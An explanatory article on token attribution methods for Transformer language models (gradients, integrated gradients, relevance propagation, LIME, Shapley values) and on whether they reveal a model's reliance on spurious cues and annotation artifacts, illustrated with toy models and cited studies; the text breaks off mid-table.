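# Token attribution scores for Transformer predictions, and whether they reveal reliance on spurious cues

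## What attribution scores are meant to show, and what a spurious cue is

Attribution methods give each piece of a text a number, its attribution score, meant to express how much that piece contributed to a language model's prediction about the text. Papers also call this score saliency, salience or importance. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores for an input of n pieces as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) of real numbers. Some methods estimate the scores by deleting or masking pieces and measuring the change in output, some take derivatives of the output, and some fit a simpler model around the one prediction.

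People often recommend attribution scores for finding out whether a model relies on something it should not. Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative correctly labels this one negative: "The plot drags and the lead actor looks bored. 4/10." It may have relied on "drags" and "bored", or it may have relied on "4/10" and would have given the same label to almost any prose before that rating. Measuring accuracy can't distinguish these cases as long as ratings and prose agree, so a developer would hope to distinguish them using attribution scores.

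### From text to prediction

Transformers are the neural network design behind most current language models. A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "4/10" typically becomes three of them. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long vector of numbers learned in training. The same token can appear anywhere in a text, so the model also needs position information. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how BERT, a widely used model from Google, forms the input vector at each position by adding a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, which distinguishes a first sentence from a second. Llama models instead build relative position into the attention step.

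Attention is the step in which places exchange information. From the vector at each place the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that a given place puts on place t is

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the result is the weighted average Σ α_t v_t. One attention layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, and a model stacks many layers. After a few of them the vector at the place of "bored" is no longer just about "bored". Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT and found that a token's own contribution to the vector at its place shrinks with every layer, although it usually remains the largest single one.

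BERT is an encoder, so every position can attend to every other. To classify a review, a final linear layer converts the vector of a special token at the start of the text into one logit per label. Logits are unbounded numbers, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 3 gives the winning label a probability of about 95%, and a gap of 6 gives it about 99.8%, so a token that doubles the gap may barely change the probability.

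Most large language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they generate text. The model maps the final vector of the last token to a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples the next token, and repeats the process. To classify a review with a decoder, one can end the prompt with "The sentiment of this review is" and compare the logits of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The attribution scores then concern the prediction of that one token.

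### Spurious cues, artifacts and shortcuts

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, give a usable test for features a model should not rely on. Let f(x) be 1 if text x has some feature and 0 if not. Let D be the distribution the collected data come from, and D* an ideal distribution in which well-trained experts label texts carefully sampled from those the model will be used on. The feature is spurious if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*.

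A spurious cue is a feature of this kind, and it is an annotation artifact if it comes from the way people wrote, selected or labelled the data. A shortcut is a decision rule that the model learns in training and that uses a spurious cue. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, recall the older name for this, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language.

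Whether a cue counts as spurious depends on the choice of D*. A rating such as "4/10" is evidence of what the reviewer thought, and it would presumably correlate with the label in any fair sample of real reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count ratings as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text that doesn't already state the answer. Someone who wants reviews sorted correctly could disagree. Attribution scores can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what people want the model to learn.

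Some cues are single tokens, such as an exclamation mark that goes with the label "toxic". Others are abstract patterns. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Schlegel and colleagues reproduce counts by McCoy and colleagues from one such dataset. Among pairs whose hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, 2,158 carry the label "entailment" and 261 do not. The cue is the overlap between the two sentences. Each word matters only because it occurs in both, and a list with one number per token has no obvious place to record that. Sun describes methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases instead, partly for this reason.

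### Artifacts in natural language inference

The best-known discovery of annotation artifacts concerns the same task. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, two large inference datasets. Each worker saw a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that workers under this procedure fall back on habits that reveal the label.

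They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than guessing.

| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Gururangan and colleagues looked for the words responsible by computing the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than expected by chance. They smoothed the counts heavily so that very rare words would not dominate. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, as were "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed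 dogs. Entailed hypotheses had generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses had modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives, and clauses of cause or purpose, since an added reason is plausible but does not follow from the caption.

Some of this may come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw an example that paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral sentence in which puppies were running "to catch a stick".

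The five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI each appear in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many weak cues. Sentence length also helps, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, which suggests that some workers wrote hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

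Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full models, which see both sentences, exploit these artifacts. They called a test pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not, and ran three strong models of the time on both groups. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is good but indirect evidence for that, because the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still far above a one-in-three guess.

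Removing the easy pairs can create new artifacts. If one drops every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it predicts those labels instead. The individual examples are also correct, since a dog is an animal and a model ought to learn that.

Inference data written by language models has the same problem as data written by crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also succeed on model-written data, and that a classifier trained on one such dataset transfers better to the others than to SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

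### The data, the model and the single prediction

It is easy to run together three questions that Pezeshkpour and colleagues keep apart:

- Does the data contain the cue?
- Does the model use it?
- Did the model use it for this prediction?

Word counts and hypothesis-only classifiers examine the data, so researchers can run them before the model of interest exists. Schlegel and colleagues caution that a good score on partial input shows that some cue is present but doesn't identify it, and that a score near chance doesn't show that the data are free of spurious cues. For example, a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

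To learn whether a model uses a cue, researchers test the model on data in which the cue no longer correlates with the label, or edit the cue and count how many outputs change. Both methods average over many inputs, so they don't show whether the model used the cue on a particular input. A model may have learned to use ratings as a shortcut and still label the review above as negative mainly because of "drags" and "bored".

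An attribution score directly describes only one prediction, so any claim about the model must be inferred from scores on many inputs. Even a reliable high score on the rating "4/10" does not show whether that rating is a spurious cue.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. When a model relies on a spurious cue, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. High scores on "drags" and "bored" look right to anyone who reads the review. If the output depended on "4/10", those scores are wrong, and nobody will investigate because they look right. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a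 defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

They therefore argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights are designed to show nothing about how the model reached its prediction.

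They also object to treating faithfulness as binary. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic will always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions.

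### Why not just look at attention?

A model with attention already computes a weight for each token, but Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that these weights do not explain its predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks (an older design that processes text word by word) with a single attention layer. In one negative film review, the attention fell on "waste", as in "what a waste of time". They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically moved it by 0.006. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers one possible explanation among others, so finding alternative weights does not refute it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had set weights by hand, one review at a time, whereas in a real model a trained component computes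 them. Wiegreffe and Pinter did manage to train whole adversarial models, which kept the predictions but moved the attention, though with less extreme weights. They then fed fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word without context. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the original weights do carry information about which words matter. But they conceded that their results should caution anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

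Transformers make the case for attention weaker, in my reading of the evidence's direction.

 

Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues in response that the weights are less arbitrary once we account for how the model computes them. In decoders, much of the attention goes to uninformative tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of it falls on the marker that opens the text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, pushed attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation in several small decoders. The weights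 on those tokens rose by 16–24%, measured at short distances, but the behaviour of GPT-2 and the smallest Llama model did not change. Attention weights also have no sign, so they cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that attention reflects one point in the computation, where the vectors may already have mixed information from several tokens. They recommend that developers who want to know which input tokens mattered use methods built for that question, most of which cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output.

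## How the scores are computed

Some methods propagate derivatives, or similar quantities, from the output back to the embeddings, which requires access to the model's weights. Others hide tokens and compare the outputs, so they work on any model that accepts queries.

In the formulas below, a text has n tokens with embeddings x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector of d numbers. The output to explain is a single number f(x), and ∇ᵢf is the vector of its derivatives with respect to xᵢ.

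A toy model makes it easier to compare the methods. Let a be 1 if a review contains an honest sentiment word, such as "bored", and 0 if not. Let b do the same for a spurious token, such as a rating. The model's score for "negative" is

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b).

Either token alone brings the output to 1, and adding the other doesn't change it. The review being explained contains both tokens, so a = b = 1. The baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, is a = b = 0.

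### Logits or probabilities

Users first have to choose which output the scores should explain. With two labels, they can take the gap between the logits, f, or the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The chain rule links the derivatives:

∇ᵢp = p(1 − p) ∇ᵢf.

For a given text, p(1 − p) is the same positive number for every token, so switching from f to p shrinks all gradients by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. When the logit gap f is 6, this factor is about 0.0025, so the scores of a confident model can look tiny. With more than two labels, the gradient of one label's probability also depends on the other labels' logits, so the ranking can change.

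The choice between logits and probabilities matters more for methods that hide tokens. Suppose that hiding one word lowers the logit gap from 6 to 3, and hiding a second word lowers it from 3 to 0. On the logit scale, both words count for 3. On the probability scale, the first loss is about 0.045 and the second about 0.45, so whichever word is hidden first looks about a tenth as important as the other.

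When a decoder completes "The sentiment of this review is", the difference between the logits of "negative" and "positive" is usually a better target for attribution than the logit of "negative" alone. The word "sentiment" in the prompt probably raises both logits, because both words fit the sentence. Subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect.

### Gradients, and how a vector becomes one number

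One forward pass and one backward pass give ∇ᵢf for every token at once. But each ∇ᵢf is a vector with hundreds or thousands of components, and a ranking needs one number per token. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list the reductions that researchers have used:

- The gradient norm, ‖∇ᵢf‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared components. Some researchers use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.
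- The mean adds the components with their signs and divides by d.
- Gradient times input is the dot product ∇ᵢf · xᵢ.

The gradient's mean, its dot product with the embedding, and its L2 norm can give conflicting scores for the same token. Take a token with gradient (3, −3) and embedding (1, 1). The mean is (3 − 3)/2 = 0, and the dot product is 3·1 + (−3)·1 = 0, but the L2 norm is √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24. A user would conclude from the mean or the dot product that the token doesn't matter, but might rank it first by L2 norm.

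The numbers differ because they measure the effects of different changes to the embedding. The norm is the rate at which f changes when the embedding moves in the steepest direction, here towards (1, −1). There may not be a real word in that direction. The dot product is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. In the example, the estimate is zero because the contributions of the two components of (1, 1) cancel. The mean corresponds to raising all components by the same amount, which seems to have no special significance, since the individual axes of an embedding generally have no fixed meaning.

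The reductions also differ in whether the scores have a sign. A norm is never negative, so a high gradient norm can belong to a token that supports the predicted label or one that counts against it. Gradient times input is positive for tokens that support the label and negative for tokens that count against it, to the accuracy of the straight-line estimate. Sorting by signed score puts strongly negative tokens at the bottom, while sorting by absolute value puts them near the top, so people looking for shortcuts have to choose between the two.

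Bastings and colleagues give an example from one BERT classifier and one film-review sentence. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model linked actors' names to labels could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

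In the toy model, a + b is 2, which is past the point where the output stops rising. The function is flat there, so both derivatives are 0, and the gradient norm and gradient times input each give every token a score of 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same problem with a single input. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although only x could have raised the output.

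### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around the flat region by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice one replaces the integral by an average over m evenly spaced points. The steps are:

1. Choose a baseline embedding for every token.
2. Build m mixtures of baseline and input, from almost all baseline to the full input.
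3. Compute the gradient at each mixture and average the m gradients.
4. For each token, take the dot product of the average with the difference between its embedding and the baseline's.

Computing the scores takes m forward and backward passes, one for each point used to approximate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral in most of their networks, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

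In the toy model, the path is a = b = α. The output is 2α until α reaches ½, and 1 after that. Each token's derivative is therefore 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference from the baseline, 1 − 0, gives each token a score of 0.5.

The case for the method rests on axioms, properties that its inventors think any attribution should have:

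- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Also, a feature on which f does not depend gets 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.
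- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in f, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

Completeness is the most useful of these in practice because it puts the scores in the units of the output. If the logit gap is 0 at the baseline and 3 for the review, and the scores for the tokens of "4/10" sum to 2.4, the method attributes 80% of the gap to the rating. Completeness also provides a quick numerical check, since m is too small if the scores don't add up to the difference between the two outputs.

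But completeness doesn't guarantee that the split is right. A method that gave the whole difference to the first token of every text would also satisfy it. The other axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman that only "path methods", which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, always satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that also respects symmetry. But they concede that averaging over several paths allows other methods that satisfy all of these axioms, including the Shapley value, which is discussed below.

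The main setting is the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the natural limit of unimportance. They admit that this baseline does not correspond to any valid text. Others use the embedding of a mask, padding or unknown-word token, or the average of all embeddings.

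The choice of baseline can hide a spurious cue. Suppose the mask token in the toy model half resembles the spurious token, so that the baseline is a = 0, b = 0.5. The path now reaches the flat region after a third of its length, and the relevant word gets 1/3 while the spurious token gets only 1/6. The scores still sum correctly, to 1 − 0.5, so the completeness check would not reveal the problem.

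The original experiments turned up at least one plausible spurious cue. A model that predicts what type of answer a question requires classified a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley as needing a yes or a no. Integrated gradients assigned credit for that prediction to the word "charles". Sundararajan and colleagues describe this as an undesirable correlation.

A newer variant also applies the method inside the network. In *Explainable AI*, Mersha and Kalita (2026) compute integrated gradients at every Transformer layer, using the vectors entering that layer as the input and a separate baseline for each layer. They sum over the components of each vector, which preserves completeness at that layer, and then combine the results with the gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights. They aim to follow how the evidence for a label builds up from layer to layer.

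This can show where in the network a cue takes effect, but the scores are harder to interpret. Attention mixes information between positions, so a high score at the position of "bored" in layer 8 may be due to a rating several words later. The completeness theorem also no longer applies once the scores are multiplied by attention gradients, so Mersha and Kalita add normalization steps meant to conserve the total. The method also takes more computation, since each layer needs its own path.

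### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also works backwards but replaces the derivatives by rules for sharing out credit. It starts with a "relevance" equal to the output logit and hands this down one layer at a time. Take a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. If output j has relevance Rⱼ, then input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢxᵢ · Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each input gets the share that it contributed to the sum. For z = 2x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. At the bottom, one adds up the relevance of a token's d components to get its score.

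The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the contributions in each layer sum to the prediction logit (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). This is close to completeness with a baseline of zero, except that part of the total can go to constants in the network (the bⱼ above) rather than to the tokens.

Attention makes conservation difficult, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a set of rules for the parts of a Transformer that the linear rule doesn't cover:

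- An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.
- Where the model multiplies attention weights by values, each of the two factors gets half the relevance. Applying the linear rule to both factors would double the total at every such product.
- Normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, also passes relevance on unchanged. Approximating it by a straight line at the actual input would lose about 99% of the relevance to a constant term.
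- For the softmax that produces attention weights sᵢ from inputs xᵢ, the rule is Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ), where R′ is the relevance arriving from above. A constant term absorbs the remainder.

The softmax rule was the main novelty. Some earlier versions of LRP forced exact conservation at the softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues asked Llama 2 a question about Mount Everest, this produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while their own rule kept scores between −4 and 4. Another earlier version treated the attention weights as constants, which is stable but lets relevance flow only through the values. A token that matters because it directs attention to another token would get no credit for that, which seems a serious gap for anyone looking for cues that work together.

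Even AttnLRP works poorly with a softmax at the output. If the winning label has a probability of almost 1, the rule gives scores of almost 0 to everything below the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues therefore leave out the final softmax and start from the logit.

One backward pass gives all the scores, so they take about as much computation as a plain gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the scores as R = x ⊙ ∇̃f, the component-by-component product of the input and a gradient ∇̃f computed with the altered rules. Implementing the rules for a new model takes some engineering. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches them to the graph of basic operations that automatic-differentiation software already records, to try to make LRP independent of the model's design.

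Researchers still disagree about what the rules should cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations skipped the feed-forward blocks, which sit between attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions for Transformers all ignore positional encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the credit due to a token's position.

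*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scheme. It starts with the output vector of the token to explain. The dot product of this vector with the final hidden vector is the token's logit. The method carries the output vector back through linearized layers, then scores each input token by the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. This takes one forward and one backward pass, but it also requires weights that set how much flows through the queries, keys and values. To make the backward signal more stable, the method uses a softmax approximation that breaks completeness.

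Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to LRP, which is that it can violate implementation invariance. Consider these two networks at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks agree for all inputs, and here both output 1. If the rule leaves out the constant −1 when distributing relevance, the network with the constant in its outer sum gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and the other gives 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. In this example, the two networks' scores also match if the constant receives its own share of relevance, as in AttnLRP's linear rule. Both networks then assign 3 and −1 to the tokens and −1 to the constant, so the tokens' scores no longer sum to the output.

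Constants also affect the scores in the toy model, where min(1, a + b) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When both tokens are present, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and both tokens receive 0.

### Leaving out one token

The simplest method that needs no access to the network's internals is to remove a token and see what happens:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i).

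For n tokens this takes n + 1 forward passes, including one for the full text. Each score sᵢ is the signed change that this particular edit causes.

When a score compares the model's prediction with and without a token, the main choice is how to remove the token. Deleting it shifts all later tokens one position earlier and may break the grammar. Replacing it with a mask token, an unknown-word token or a zero vector keeps the positions but may give the model an input unlike anything in its training. AtMan, one of the methods Achtibat and colleagues tested, leaves the text unchanged and scales down the attention scores that point to the token, but this requires access to the model's internals.

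The scores also depend on how many tokens are removed at once. If "4/10" consists of three tokens, removing only the "4" leaves "/10", which the model may still process as a rating. Removing all three together is a better test, but it requires either suspecting the rating beforehand or trying all short spans.

In the toy model, removing either the legitimate word or the spurious token leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, because the other is enough to produce it. Both therefore get a score of 0.

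Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the choice of a mask token by averaging over everything that could have stood in the token's place. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the prompt token at place i is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ].

The denominator is a weighted average of the probability of the same response, computed with each token in the vocabulary placed in turn at position i. Tokens that fit the rest of the prompt better get more weight. A decoder only predicts forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute the weights from ordinary next-token probabilities. They multiply the probability of the candidate given what comes before it by the probability of what comes after it given the candidate.

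A token's score is positive if the token made the response more likely than a typical replacement would have, and negative if it made the response less likely. One Llama model split "Passage" into two tokens and gave the second, "age", a negative score, with "entence" as a preferred replacement. When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model's rambling answer became more coherent.

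The method has no settings to tune, but it requires a lot of computation. Applied literally, the formula has the model score the rest of the text once per vocabulary entry for each prompt token, and vocabularies contain tens of thousands of entries or more. The experiments used seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each.

It could also miss the spurious cues that the search is meant to find. After "The plot drags and the lead actor looks bored", the likely ratings are all low. Replacing the 4 with a 2 or a 3 would leave the label negative, so the 4 would score close to 0 even if the model relied only on the rating. More generally, a spurious cue occurs alongside genuine evidence in the data, and the better the rest of the text predicts the cue, the less difference it makes to treat the cue as unknown. When few replacements fit, Shilpika and colleagues interpret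 scores near zero as a sign that the context already implies the token.

### LIME

Leaving out one token at a time can't reveal what happens when several are missing. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. For text it works as follows:

1. Represent the text by a list z of ones, one for each word.
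2. Draw N variations. For each, pick at random how many words to keep and then which ones, and set the rest to 0.
3. Run the model on each variation and record its output, originally the probability of the label.
4. Give each variation a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the full text and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ that minimizes Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², using at most K words.

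The scores are the signed coefficients wᵢ, and the limit K keeps the explanation short. Computing them takes N runs of the model, however long the text is. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples, which took under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about ten minutes for a large image network. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used between 100 and 3,000 samples.

In one of the original LIME examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" had an accuracy of 94%, but LIME gave high scores to spurious cues from the message headers, such as the word "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

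LIME has more settings than the other methods here. Users choose what to put in place of hidden words, how many samples to draw, the distance function, σ and K. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. Using [MASK] as the replacement adds a further complication for BERT, because that token appears in its pretraining but not in its fine-tuning. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is why the unknown-word token worked better in most of their settings.

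The toy model has only four input variations, so no sampling is necessary. The output is 0 with both tokens hidden and 1 in the other three cases. If all four variations get equal weight, a token's coefficient is the average output with it minus the average output without it, which is (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for both tokens. The constant w₀ is 0.25, so the linear model predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for the full review. The true output is 1, but LIME does not require its scores to add up to the model's output.

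The weights can change this result a lot. Suppose the full review has weight 1, the two variations with one token have weight 0.5 each, and the empty one has weight 0.1. The best fit then gives each token a score of only 0.2. As the weight of the empty variation goes to 0, so do both scores, because the other three variations all have an output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME has no guarantee of sampling beyond the flat part of the function. A user who narrows σ to get a more "local" explanation moves the scores away from those of integrated gradients and towards those of leaving out one token.

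### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to text, it adds the tokens one at a time in some order, starting from nothing, and credits each with the change in output when it arrives. It then averages over all possible orders. In the equivalent form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use, with v(S) for the output when only the tokens in the set S are visible,

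sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain token i.

In the toy model, the two tokens can be added in either order. If the genuine token is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the spurious token then adds nothing. If the spurious token is added first, the reverse happens. Averaging over the two orders gives each token a score of 0.5.

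Lundberg and Lee show that if the output is written as a constant plus one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores sum to the difference from the output for the empty text, absent features get 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, but the two methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is always the smaller of the two along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither feature raises the output unless the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

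The exact formula needs the output for every subset of tokens. With 20 tokens that is 2²⁰, or about a million, forward passes. There are two common ways to approximate it:

- Sample some random orders and average over those. Each order takes about n forward passes.
- Use Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to random maskings, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values if one includes every masking.

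For a masking that keeps k of n tokens, the Kernel SHAP weight is (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs on those two texts. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats both LIME and Kernel SHAP as fits of a simple function to the model, and the weights are a major difference between them. With 20 tokens, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.05 to a masking that keeps 1 or 19 tokens, and about one millionth to one that keeps 10. LIME would give little weight to a text with only one token left, because it is far from the original.

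The regression usually needs fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports much more accurate estimates from it than from sampled orders, on decision trees with 10 and with 100 features. Kernel SHAP is still hard to run on large language models, and Achtibat and colleagues left it out of their tests on them because of the computation it requires.

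As with leaving out one token, someone has to decide what the model sees in place of hidden tokens. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the visible features, averaging over what the hidden ones are likely to be. They then simplify this by treating features as independent of each other. For spurious cues the simplification makes a large difference. Take a model that uses only the spurious token, f = b, and data in which the honest word and the spurious token always occur together, in half of the reviews:

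| What the model sees for hidden tokens | Honest word | Spurious token |
|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 1 |
| The average over reviews that match the visible tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the relevant word and the spurious token always appear together in the reviews, seeing the relevant word is enough to infer the spurious token, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. The relevant word gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. Filling in likely values keeps the text natural, but the scores then reflect correlations in the data as well as what the model uses.

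*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to explain single tokens of generated text, such as a year or a name in an answer based on a document. It computes exact values quickly by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For every token in the document, it stores a vector that represents the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the document tokens whose preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and these document tokens vote on what comes next. A document token's Shapley value measures how often its vote turns a wrong prediction into the right one, or the reverse.

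This method seems well suited to checking where a fact came from, but it has a basic limitation for finding spurious cues. A vote can only help if the document token is the same as the token in the answer, so no other token can get a positive score. An exclamation mark that made a model answer "toxic" could not show up as a cause. The scores also describe the voting predictor, not the language model, which may have produced its answer differently.

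### Redundant cues

The methods give different scores on the toy model, and both results are correct because they measure different things. Methods that give both tokens 0 measure how much the output would change if one token changed and everything else stayed the same. Methods that give each token 0.5 divide the whole difference in output between the review and the baseline among the tokens.

The table compares the toy model with two others that also output 1 when both tokens are present and 0 when neither is. Its entries are each token's scores.

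| Method | min(1, a + b): either is enough | (a + b)/2: each adds half | a·b: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
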